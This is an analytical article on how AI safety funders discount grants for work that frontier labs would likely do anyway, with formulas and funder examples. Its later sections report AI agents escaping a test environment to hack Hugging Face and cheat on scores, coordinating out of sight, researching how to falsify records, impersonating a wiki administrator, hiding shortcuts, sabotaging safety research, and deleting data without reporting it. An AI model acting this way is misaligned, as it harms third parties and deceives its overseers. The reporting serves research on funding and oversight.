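# "Labs will do this anyway": how AI safety funders discount work that frontier labs are likely to do

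## What the rule says and how funders use it

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behavior their makers didn't intend. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, pay for a large part of this research through their own safety teams. Philanthropic funders pay for another part, mostly at nonprofits and universities or by independent researchers. Because the labs have vastly more money, some philanthropic funders ask of each proposal whether a lab would do the same work without their help. When they think it would, they lower their estimate of the proposal's value, and this reduction is the discount.

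The rule is based on counterfactual value, which is the difference a grant makes compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose a funder pays a researcher $50,000 to build a test of whether AI models can write malware. If a lab would have published an equally good test in the same month, the grant changes almost nothing, however good the researcher's test is.

Funders usually apply the rule to evals and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Evals test what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave, and developers and outsiders use them to judge its risks. RLHF trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. In the usual version, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from those comparisons to predict which answers people prefer, and the first model is then trained to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Labs use both evals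 and RLHF to build their products, so a funder can easily imagine them paying for more.

### The funders

Manifund is a platform where people post projects publicly and ask for donations. It also runs a regranting programme that gives AI safety experts budgets to spend at their own discretion. In its 2025 announcement, Manifund describes budgets of $100,000 or more and typical early grants of $5,000 to $50,000, which can reach a bank account within a week because no committee has to agree. The first ten regrantors for that year included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and two people from organisations that specialise in evals, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Joel Becker of METR. So some of the people who might apply the discount are unusually well placed to guess what labs and evals groups will do next.

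The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) also makes small grants, but through an application process. LTFF's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023) reports that the fund received 878 applications between March 2022 and March 2023 and funded 263 of them, with an average grant of about $34,600. One fund manager investigates each application and scores it from −5 to +5, and other managers may add their own scores. The fund makes the grant if the average score is above a threshold.

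Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, makes larger grants. Its AI safety grants tend to run from the high hundreds of thousands of dollars into the low millions, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* (2024), and smaller applicants usually have to seek funding elsewhere.

### What they have said

Ryan Kidd, a Manifund regrantor who runs the research training programme MATS, comes closest to stating the rule. On his Manifund profile, he describes regranting as a chance to fund public-benefit research in areas that "lack adequate incentive mechanisms", and the first priority he lists is neglected safety work that may have no near-term commercial payoff. He doesn't mention labs in that passage or discourage researchers from working on evals, but the reasoning extends to labs because a company that expects to profit from a piece of safety work already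 has an incentive to do it. Kidd also asks for incubators that would start for-profit companies in evals, red-teaming (attacking a model to expose its weaknesses) and interpretability (working out how a model's internals produce its behaviour). He evidently wants more of this work and thinks investors could pay for some of it.

In *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024), Kidd explicitly considers the labs' work when explaining a $25,000 grant to PIBBSS, an organisation that helps academics from other disciplines move into AI safety. PIBBSS mainly supported exploratory research, some of it unlikely to succeed. As an overall strategy for reducing risk, Kidd prefers the MATS portfolio, which is about half basic and half applied research. But given the research that labs conduct and MATS supports, he thinks the PIBBSS approach "makes a lot of sense", since it covers work "particularly neglected by existing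 institutions". An additional dollar can therefore do more good in the portfolio he would rate lower on its own, because others already fund the alternative.

For the same reason, he feared most that PIBBSS was drifting towards mainstream interpretability, and he called that drift a mistake. A PIBBSS mentor who works on interpretability objected in the comments under *Why I funded PIBBSS*. The mentor wrote that calling the work "mainstream" suggests it could simply happen at MATS, whereas PIBBSS would take people with unusual backgrounds whom a more selective programme might reject, and who might bring new ideas the field needs. The exchange is about two nonprofits, but the objection also applies to labs, because two groups working on the same topic can produce different results.

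LTFF has published one statement that resembles the rule. In the payout report for May 2023 to March 2024, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) announced a higher bar for grants in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network's internal computations. They explained that funding and hiring in the area were "now less neglected outside of LTFF", and they hoped to steer people towards other agendas. They called the change mild to moderate. "Outside of LTFF" includes other donors as well as labs, and the managers were judging how crowded a whole field had become, a looser test than whether a lab will carry out a particular project.

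The same report describes a case in which a lab did do overlapping work, and informed people disagreed about how much the outside work had added even after both groups had results. LTFF had paid independent researchers to study sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret, and Anthropic published very similar research at around the same time. Linchuan Zhang, the report's main author, counted the work of both groups among the most meaningful advances of 2023. A senior figure in technical AI safety who read a draft strongly disagreed, saying that only Anthropic's results were strong enough to justify building on. Zhang found this argument plausible but was not fully persuaded. Zhang and colleagues also report the belief that Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers, which would be a benefit that a comparison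 of the papers would miss.

The report also mentions RLHF in connection with a different objection. When LTFF paid $40,000 to turn research on steering language models into an academic paper, its managers worried that better steering would make AI systems easier to sell and so speed up their development. Zhang and colleagues note that the same concern applies to RLHF and other "commercially relevant" alignment work. This objection is about doing harm and would hold even if no lab planned to do the research, so an applicant who hears that a project is "too commercial" should ask which objection the funder means.

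The Long-Term Future Fund's account of its scoring does not include a test for lab duplication. To show donors what their money would buy, the fund created fictional applications by blending real ones, then sorted them by the budget at which it would fund each. One was a nine-month collaboration on safety evaluations for $75,000, which cleared the fund's earlier threshold of 2.5 but probably not the 2.9 then in force. Another, $11,000 for human ratings in a study comparing ways to fine-tune language models, cleared only the older threshold of 2.0. An interpretability project costing $120,000 ranked above both. This ranking is weak evidence of a discount for work labs would do anyway, because the scores also reflect the quality of the applicants and the examples are composites. Elsewhere, the fund argues for paying for some technical research outside the labs as a check on them, which is a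 reason not to discount every overlap with lab work.

Coefficient Giving's published requests suggest that it does not apply the discount as a blanket rule. Its call for AI governance proposals lists model evaluations both as a technical tool for governance and as a practice that frontier companies could adopt or governments could require. Another post attributes the field's large gaps mainly to a shortage of promising applications. Those gaps include projects to develop better model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave, even though OpenAI and Anthropic already write them for their own models. The discount is therefore documented as a stated rule mainly among individual regrantors, chiefly in Kidd's writing.

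### A different worry: other philanthropists

Funders say far more about a related habit, avoiding grants that another philanthropist would make. Manifund wrote in its 2025 announcement that its donors "aren't excited to funge against OpenPhil dollars". To funge is to pay for something that someone else would have paid for, which in effect frees their money for their next choice. Manifund therefore prefers local, small and fast grants. It was less keen on a regrant to MATS, a well-known organisation with a public record, than on regrants to the individual researchers the regrantor was mentoring there. It also warns regrantors against overthinking the point, since Open Philanthropy may hold back to protect its reputation, lack information or be wrong.

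The habit affects how funders judge grants in hindsight. In its fundraising post for 2026, Manifund lists the $335,000 that its regrantors gave Apollo Research in 2023 among its best grants, but calls it less exciting than some others because $2 million from Open Philanthropy and another philanthropic funder had come first. Kidd similarly wrote in *Why I funded PIBBSS* that his donation was "not very counterfactual here", given the organisation's large budget, so he gave only the minimum the project had asked for.

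It is unclear how often philanthropists consider the same projects. In the *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* thread, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker estimated that only about 10% of LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy. The grantmaker added that Open Philanthropy's staff were so short of time that people shouldn't read much into a project not having received its funding.

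If a funder turns down a project and another philanthropist pays for it, the same team does the same work and publishes the same results, so the funder only has to estimate how likely the other philanthropist is to pay. If a lab does the work instead, different people build a different version, under the lab's control and for its purposes, so the funder also has to judge how good that version would be.

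### The arithmetic

A short formula makes this precise. It is an illustration of the reasoning, and none of the funders above has published one like it. Let V be the value of the project if the grant goes ahead. Let p be the probability that a lab does the work if the grant is not made, and let s be the share of the project's value that the lab's version would deliver, allowing for lateness, secrecy, bias and quality. Without the grant, the world can expect p × s × V. With it, the world gets V. The difference is

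counterfactual value = V × (1 − p × s)

and the discount is the part that drops out, V × p × s.

A funder might have to choose between an evals project with V = 100 that a lab is quite likely to duplicate (p = 0.8) and exploratory research with V = 50 that labs will probably ignore.

| Project | V | p | s | Counterfactual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evals project, if the lab's version is nearly as good | 100 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 28 |
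| Evals project, if the lab's version is much poorer | 100 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 68 |
| Exploratory research | 50 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 45.5 |

The exploratory research ranks far ahead when s is 0.9 and far behind when s is 0.4, with the ranking flipping at an s of about 0.68. The lab's intentions are the same in the first two rows.

A funder who says only that "labs will do this anyway" has estimated p and implicitly assumed that s is 1. In the example, that assumption makes the evals project worth 20, less than half as much as its rival. If s is actually 0.4, the project would be worth 60 even to a funder who was certain that a lab would do the work. A funder can therefore estimate p correctly and still rank projects wrongly because of an error in s.

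The formula simplifies in at least two ways. It assumes that the lab's version adds nothing once the funded one exists, but two independent tests of the same model may be worth more than one. It also assumes that the grant doesn't change the lab's plans. If a lab drops its own version because a good public one has appeared, its researchers can work on something else, which is a further benefit of the grant. Both simplifications make the discount too large.

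### What regrantors have paid for

Regrantors still fund evals, so they do not apply the discount as a ban. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants worth about $2.0 million for its 2025 cycle, which ran from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. Inspect Evals, an open collection of ready-made tests for AI models, received $50,000 from three regrantors: about $20,000 each from Kidd and Nanda, and $10,000 from Hobbhahn. Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems, received $10,000 from each of four regrantors, including Kidd and Nanda. Becker put $41,000 into a project on models' skill at offensive hacking. Smaller grants for evals software, statistical analysis of eval results and checks on auditing methods bring the total to roughly $175,000, or about 9% of the cycle. The share would be higher under a broader definition of evals that included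 Becker's $72,000 grant to AI Digest, which makes public demonstrations of AI systems. He made that grant partly because he wanted ways of evaluating AI outside standard benchmarks.

Manifund counts several earlier evals grants among its successes, including Apollo and a $190,000 grant in January 2024 for the WMDP benchmark, a set of 3,600 questions that measures a model's hazardous knowledge. The benchmark has become a standard test in research on making models forget such knowledge.

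Two of the three largest sums in the 2025 cycle went to work that a frontier lab would be unlikely to take on. Forethought, which studies how society might handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, received $365,000, and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong and a conference venue, received $135,000. The second-largest sum, $150,000, went to Lyptus Research, a young AI safety research group in Sydney. The money for Forethought and Lightcone is consistent with the discount, but the reasons regrantors gave mostly concern other things. Forethought's supporters mainly praise its work. On the Manifund page, two of Lightcone's backers, Lauren Mangla and Thomas Larsen, mention its trouble getting money from the usual funders, and Nanda says the existing funding system had missed a blogging fellowship, but these remarks are about other philanthropists rather than labs.

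Such a list contains only the grants that regrantors made, so it can't show how often the discount led them to reject a proposal. Even a list of rejections would be incomplete, because regrantors often seek out projects themselves instead of waiting for applications. If a regrantor never contacts a researcher with an idea for a benchmark because they expect DeepMind to build it anyway, there is no record of that decision.

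## Whether labs will do the work

To apply the discount, a funder has to forecast what a company will do over the next year or two. The usual reason to expect a high p is that safety work is good for business. A chatbot that insults customers or leaks their data costs its developer sales, and a model that causes serious harm can bring lawsuits and new regulation.

### The equilibrium argument

A 2026 version of this reasoning treats a lab's safety budget as an equilibrium. The lab can spend its next dollar on safety or on capabilities (making its models more powerful). It funds safety work until another dollar spent there would bring only as much commercial benefit as a dollar spent on capabilities.

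Suppose a lab would reach that point after spending $100 million on safety, and a donor pays for $1 million of outside research that the lab finds as useful as its own. The lab now reaches the same point after spending $99 million, and it earns more by spending the remaining $1 million on capabilities. The total amount of safety work doesn't change. In the earlier formula, p and s are both 1, even if the lab never planned this particular project, as long as it was willing to buy the same amount of commercially useful safety in some form.

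If the results are public, every lab that uses them can cut back in the same way. According to this argument, the extra capabilities spending isn't very important, because labs' safety budgets are small. The larger problem is that the grant achieves roughly nothing.

The argument applies much less to work that lowers the risk of human extinction but does little to protect a company's commercial interests. Its author would still fund ambitious alignment research that may only be useful later, ways to verify an international treaty on AI, and policy advocacy. In a review of the field commissioned by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Michael Dickens also favours advocacy, partly because AI companies already invest significantly in technical safety. Companies spend money on policy too, but Dickens believes they do so mostly to oppose safety regulation, so a funder has little reason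 to expect them to pay for the advocacy he wants. He hadn't seriously tried to estimate the sums involved.

A separate part of the argument concerns visible incidents, which make companies, governments and the public more aware of the risks and lead them to put more effort into safety. That effort prevents further incidents, so awareness fades and effort falls again. A grant that prevents a visible incident may therefore reduce later safety work, even if no lab would have done the funded project itself. This adjustment in effort can be slow and uneven, and it stops working once AI systems are able to take over, because the next failure might then leave nobody able to respond. Ambitious alignment research and treaty verification largely avoid this objection too, because they have little effect on how many incidents people see in the meantime.

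The budget argument makes the strong assumption that a lab will notice the outside work, trust it and treat it as a replacement for its own. But outside research can make a lab's own safety spending more valuable. For example, if customers start comparing models on a public benchmark for dangerous behaviour, a lab gains more from improving its score and so may spend more on safety. A lab may also be short of good safety researchers rather than money, in which case an outside team adds work that the lab couldn't have bought.

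The argument's author thinks funders have made many bad decisions but doubts that this mistake has mattered much so far. Until recently, labs had little commercial reason to do work relevant to existential risk. The author believes this changed in 2026 with the Hugging Face incident, and that funders should now be more wary of projects a lab might publish within a couple of months.

### What the Hugging Face incident revealed about incentives

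In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). The models were trying to cheat on the test and obtained information that raised their scores.

The incident is relevant to an older disagreement about how much safety work commercial incentives will lead companies to do. One side argues that any company deploying language models has to run evals, attack its own systems to find weaknesses, and monitor what they do, whether or not a donor pays for it. The other side says that competition pushes companies to release the next model as fast as they can.

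OpenAI was running the eval itself, which supports the first side, but its monitoring was much less consistent. An OpenAI employee told Booth anonymously that the company carefully monitors its internal agents on Codex, its coding platform, but that models being evaluated run on a separate system that it doesn't monitor by default. A funder who assumed that OpenAI must monitor its agents would therefore have been wrong about the system where the trouble started.

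The newsletter Interconnects blames competition and San Francisco's culture for labs not watching their models closely enough. It says that OpenAI sometimes didn't learn of its models' hacks for weeks, and that other labs would probably respond just as slowly. Most of the evidence for that prediction comes from OpenAI, but Booth also describes an earlier case at Anthropic, in which a model that had gained unauthorised access emailed a researcher who was having lunch in a park.

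Regulation puts less pressure on labs than the argument about lawsuits and new laws might suggest. In July 2026, no law governed the security of models that companies run internally. California and New York had passed laws requiring large developers to disclose critical safety incidents, but only if the incident could kill or seriously injure over 50 people or destroy property worth over $1 billion. OpenAI therefore had no legal duty to disclose what had happened.

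OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first treated the break-in mainly as a security issue and later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. A proposal to build monitoring for models under evaluation might therefore have deserved a low p in June 2026 and a much higher one by the autumn.

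### RLHF in hindsight

RLHF is the usual example of safety research that labs would have done anyway, but people who know its history well still disagree about whether that is true. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and defended that work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). When he began, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical. He wanted a working version because the same ingredients would be necessary for more ambitious methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. OpenAI's first RLHF project succeeded in 2017, and a larger team finished its first version for language models in 2019.

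Christiano believes that labs would have developed RLHF without this work. In the discussion under his essay, he wrote that it was "definitely going to be done sooner or later", and that commercial developers would have worked on it once it mattered to them. He thought that John Schulman, whose team he credits with building ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or found something equally good.

He doesn't say how much earlier RLHF arrived. His closest estimate is a "wild" guess that his work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He thought the main benefit of starting early was extra time for the harder problems that come after RLHF. But he concedes that much of the follow-up research didn't work well on models the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Researchers could have left RLHF to others and spent those years on methods that worked at a smaller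 scale. This supports the discount, because being early is worth less when nobody can yet build on the result.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, disputed in the comments that RLHF was inevitable. He pointed out that no other capabilities-focused lab had set up its own RLHF training before ChatGPT appeared, except Anthropic, which he set aside because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He didn't find Schulman a convincing counterexample either, since Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have left RLHF alone if someone had persuaded him it would speed up commercial AI. Habryka added that some researchers had earlier defended their RLHF work by saying it plausibly wouldn't happen without them.

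The two also disagreed about how much RLHF had contributed to ChatGPT's success. Habryka thought RLHF was responsible for most of it. Christiano put more weight on the convenient chat interface and on public surprise at how good language models had become, and thought training on examples of good conversations would have had a similar effect. If Habryka is right, rival labs had a strong commercial reason to develop RLHF and still hadn't done so. A funder can't infer a high p from commercial value alone, because the company also has to recognise that value and choose this way of capturing it.

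Even if Christiano is right and p was close to 1, the labs' version would have come later, which lowers s in the formula. RLHF is also an imperfect precedent for a grant decision because the people who developed it early for safety reasons worked inside a lab. Its history is better evidence of what OpenAI's other employees and competitors would have done than of what an outside grant would have added.

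### What labs publish

Counting the labs' published papers is a more systematic way to estimate p. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) did this for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They wanted to help other funders avoid duplicating the companies' work. They included papers from January 2022 to July 2024 that were about developing AI safely and that either appeared on a company's website or had a first author who worked there. They sorted the resulting 80 papers into nine approaches, and added two more that researchers elsewhere were pursuing but for which they found no lab papers.

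They then asked whether each approach would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful, and used the answers to predict what labs would do over the next few years.

| Approach | Lab papers | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback, including RLHF | 31 | No clear reason for a large fall |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | No clear reason for a large fall |
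| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | No clear reason for a large fall |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | No clear reason for a large fall |
| Studying and reducing power-seeking | 3 | Some increase |
| Honest AI | 3 | Some increase |
| Safety by design | 2 | Continued neglect |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Some increase |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Continued neglect |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Continued neglect |
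| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | Some increase |

The count supports a high p for RLHF and its successors, which make up 39% of the papers. Safety evaluations account for only 11%, but labs may run many evals without writing papers. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that unpublished work is a potentially significant gap in their data. They also searched for particular words in paper titles, so they missed *Melting Pot*, a set of DeepMind tests for cooperation between AI agents. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher, commented on Zach Stein-Perlman's (2024) post about the study that the dataset lacked about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability output. The count is therefore better evidence that labs are active in an area than that they are ignoring it.

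A newer count, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), covers more companies and a longer period. It started with 9,439 papers on generative AI from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. Of these, 1,178 dealt with safety and reliability. It found that corporate research was increasingly concentrated on alignment and on pre-release testing and evaluation, while attention to problems that appear once a model is in use, such as bias, had waned. Its definition of alignment includes RLHF, so labs were concentrating on the two kinds of work that funders most often discount. A project that studies the harms of released models would deserve a lower p, even if its author also calls it an evaluation. The two counts aren't fully independent, because the newer one takes some of its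 Anthropic and OpenAI papers from the IAPS collection.

### How the IAPS forecast has fared

Delaney and colleagues expected labs to keep neglecting three areas, and they were wrong about at least one, model organisms of misalignment. These are AI models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour and test remedies. Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would avoid this research because it could alarm the public, encourage regulation and increase their legal liability, without improving their products.

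Anthropic did a good deal of this work anyway. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), its researchers and their collaborators trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it, and three succeeded. Later that year, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, another Anthropic group found that a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in other ways, including by sabotaging safety research. Delaney and colleagues had noted that Anthropic researchers pioneered the approach and might continue it against the company's incentives. But they had deliberately left the values of employees and leaders out of their analysis, and those values may explain much of the error.

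OpenAI also took up the subject in 2025, after outside researchers found that training a model to write insecure code could make it behave maliciously in unrelated conversations. OpenAI's researchers reproduced the effect and traced it to patterns inside the model. The outside work probably prompted OpenAI's. IAPS similarly forecast that labs would be more likely to study control (keeping a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned) if outsiders first showed that it was promising. A funder who sees a lab working on a topic should therefore ask whether the lab would have started without the outsiders' work. If it wouldn't have, p was low when those outsiders applied for money, and the lab's later work is part of what their grants achieved.

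The forecast for multi-agent safety, which concerns risks from interactions between AI systems, is also becoming less convincing. Google DeepMind researchers proposed ways to govern large groups of interacting agents in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). The Hugging Face incident then gave labs a more pressing reason to study such groups. According to the newsletter Platformer, OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research investigate how a swarm of agents had coordinated the attack, and the researchers published a 91-page report. Delaney and colleagues had expected companies to hesitate partly because it's hard to assign blame when several developers' systems interact, but every agent in this incident belonged to OpenAI.

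Safety by design means finding ways to build AI that are fundamentally safer than today's deep learning, for example with mathematical proofs that a system's risk stays below some limit. The reasons for expecting labs to neglect it have changed least, since labs still build their products with deep learning. Even if labs neglect it, others may fund it. Delaney and colleagues point out that a British government agency had committed £59 million to one version of the idea.

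### Labs change their plans

Forecasts also fail because labs reorganise. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. One of its projects had used GPT-4 to explain what individual neurons do in an older model, and Delaney and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether OpenAI would continue such work. Leike joined Anthropic to carry on with AI-assisted safety research. These changes may have had little effect on p for a funder who needed only one lab to pursue the subject, but a funder counting on OpenAI's public commitment would have had to revise the estimate within a year.

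Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its priorities. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey announced that the team would put less effort into explaining neural networks completely, which had proved difficult, and more into safety work that could prove useful within 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are among the more promising results, and Anthropic already uses them in monitoring. The change gives funders more reason to expect Anthropic to build practical monitoring tools, and less reason to reject long-term work on a full explanation on the assumption that Anthropic will do it.

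## What a lab's own version may lack

Even a funder who is certain that a lab will do some piece of work has to estimate s, the share of the value that the lab's version would provide. Philanthropic funders give reasons for a low s when they raise money for outside research. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which launched in December 2023 to pay for work against catastrophic risks from AI, gives four reasons in *The case for independent AI safety funding*. First, labs want to develop AI quickly to benefit their investors, so they may play down serious risks or overrate their own ability to contain them. Second, labs have a large influence on public debate, and researchers who don't work for them may find it easier to dissent. Third, labs favour research methods that suit their strengths. Fourth, labs fund established researchers but put little effort into training newcomers.

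The fund benefits if donors believe all this, but some of it weakens the case for a common kind of application. The fund lists dangerous-capability evals, which test whether a model could help with tasks such as building weapons, among the work that labs already favour. That concedes a fairly high p for those evals, so the case for funding them depends on s. The point about newcomers is easy to miss when comparing only the two sets of results. If a grant also turns a graduate student into a safety researcher, the lab's version provides none of that benefit.

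### Conflicts of interest

A lab that tests its own model decides which dangers to look for, how hard to look and what to report. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that a lab is more tempted to test leniently when governments will use the results to regulate it. The risk of lenient testing also depends on whether outsiders can check the work. Developers can train a model to hide a particular capability or to hit a chosen score.

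OpenAI and a group of outside researchers both published reports on the Hugging Face break-in in late August 2026, which allows an unusually direct comparison. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and how about 700 of the agents joined the attack. It quotes the reasoning that the models wrote as they worked, and describes their research into falsifying records of their actions. OpenAI's report reconstructs the events and explains why its safeguards failed, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that it had "essentially no verbatim model reasoning". Readers would have learned much less about why the agents cooperated from OpenAI's report alone, though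 it was the better source on the company's plans to prevent a repeat, which METR's inquiry didn't cover.

Labs do sometimes publish findings that embarrass them. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a mistake in one of its training runs. A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the reasoning the model writes as it works, which taught the model not to mention its shortcuts. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The finding is useful to anyone training a model, and an outside group could hardly have made it, because only Google could see the run.

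Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in internal alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. Shelving a finished model is expensive, so the decision is better evidence of honest testing than a favourable result would have been. But outsiders can't tell from such disclosures how many other bad results a lab has not disclosed.

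### Results that stay private or come late

OpenAI had kept at least one incident to itself. In early September 2026, outside researchers revealed that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work together on tasks. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, writes that the agents were impersonating one of the wiki's administrators by late May and that OpenAI seems to have known about the episode for months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, reached the same conclusion about what OpenAI knew, partly because someone had visited the wiki from OpenAI's network addresses right before the activity stopped. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, reports that within two weeks OpenAI had disclosed six more incidents and a framework for reporting misalignment. The timing suggests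 that the outside work hastened these disclosures, though OpenAI may already have been preparing them.

Delay alone can lower s considerably. Suppose a test is equally useful in each of the 24 months before models outgrow it. If a lab finishes the same test on the same day as an outside team but publishes it nine months later, the public gets 15 months of use from the lab's version, so s is about 0.63.

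Some secrecy is justified. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) acknowledges that many details relevant to safety and security are legitimately confidential, and a full account of how to extract weapons advice from a model would help people misuse it. How much secrecy lowers s depends on who needs the result. If a test is meant to help the developer fix a model before release, a private result can deliver nearly all the value, but a regulator, customer or rival lab gets almost nothing from a result that stays inside the company.

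### Comparing companies

Labs mostly test their own models with their own methods, so a reader can't compare their scores. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, says that outside assessors also design their studies differently from one another, which makes their results hard to compare. Scores are easier to compare when someone runs the same test on every lab's models.

A current example is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It has 17 benchmarks, including one that measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Gray Swan puts each agent through 25 scenarios and repeats every variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

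The cheating rates of the 20 models range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the margins of error are wide, with Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1% having a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. The exact order of the best models therefore means little, but the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be noise. Google's newest models did much better on a different benchmark, which tests whether instructions hidden in outside content can hijack an agent. If Google could choose which of the two results to publish, it could make its models look much safer or much less safe.

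The model with the lowest cheating rate is one that OpenAI released in November, after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. This result offers some outside support for the company's internal standards, although cheating is only one of the behaviours that worried OpenAI.

Labs can make comparisons too. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published the results. But the exercise covered only two companies, and both had agreed to take part. A lab can allow broader comparisons by publishing a benchmark with its code, so that anyone can run it on any model they can access. In that case the lab's version may be nearly as good as an outsider's.

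Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and keeps full editorial control, according to its press release, *Gray Swan Launches Frontier Hazard Tracker* (IT Business Net, 2026). It has a conflict-of-interest policy, which it needs because it also sells private evaluations to AI labs. It developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it tests. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest of the tested models to break in Gray Swan's public contest in November, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

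Because p counts only what labs would do, the funder's estimate misses testing by companies and governments that covers several labs' models. In August 2026, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported on a British evaluation in which agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took unauthorised actions online. A funder considering another public ranking of cheating should compare it with Gray Swan's, even if no lab would ever produce such a ranking. Philanthropy has a clearer role where a test has no likely customer, whereas the benchmarks that Gray Swan built with Nvidia cover subjects that businesses already worry about, such as data protection and harmful content.

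### Methods that also improve the product

A lab has good reason to choose safety methods that also improve its product, and RLHF is the standard example. But a model trained on people's ratings may learn to please them in ways that aren't good for them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main ChatGPT model, within days of its release because it flattered users excessively. The following month, the company attributed the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for flattery, and users in a trial of the update seemed to like it.

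Users soon complained, and OpenAI reversed the change and explained what had gone wrong. Commercial pressure can correct a fault that people notice and dislike, but it is less effective when people enjoy the fault. Outside research on how ratings distort training could therefore add something that a lab's work on better ratings would not, even if both projects are called RLHF.

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund claims more broadly that labs largely neglect some basic areas of research, including adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attacks). But the IAPS count included many lab papers on robustness to unusual inputs and on interpretability, although it didn't separate out interpretability on small models, which the fund considers neglected. The fund also doesn't mention that a lab can try product-minded methods on its largest models straight away and use them if they work, while an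 outside method may never reach a model that people use. It does say that labs have later adopted some methods from nonprofits and universities, which is a benefit of funding the early work.

### Which evals need an outsider

Thurnherr and colleagues offer a way to divide the work. They first ask who has the expertise, money, classified information and model access needed to build a given eval. Among those who do, they ask who would be quickest, who is independent enough given how serious the risk is, and whether others could detect a faulty test. The last question matters because a conflict of interest does less damage if outsiders can check the result.

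They apply this to three examples. The first is a test of whether a model will give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons. Testers have nearly full access to the model's internals, and the test may require classified information, so Thurnherr and colleagues assign it to government bodies such as AI safety institutes. The second is a human-uplift study, which measures how much a model helps people with a task, in this case one relevant to making biological weapons from unclassified information. This takes specialist knowledge but little special access, so they recommend funding several outside groups. They recommend the same for the third, tests of cyber misuse in which testers can only send the model requests and read its answers.

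In both cases that suit outside groups, the paper adds that governments might also require companies to build evals that others can verify, so it treats both versions as valuable. It also gives labs a real role in evals that demand a lot of expertise and access, even though several of its many authors work for groups that build evals, including Apollo Research and SecureBio, and might be expected to favour outside testing.

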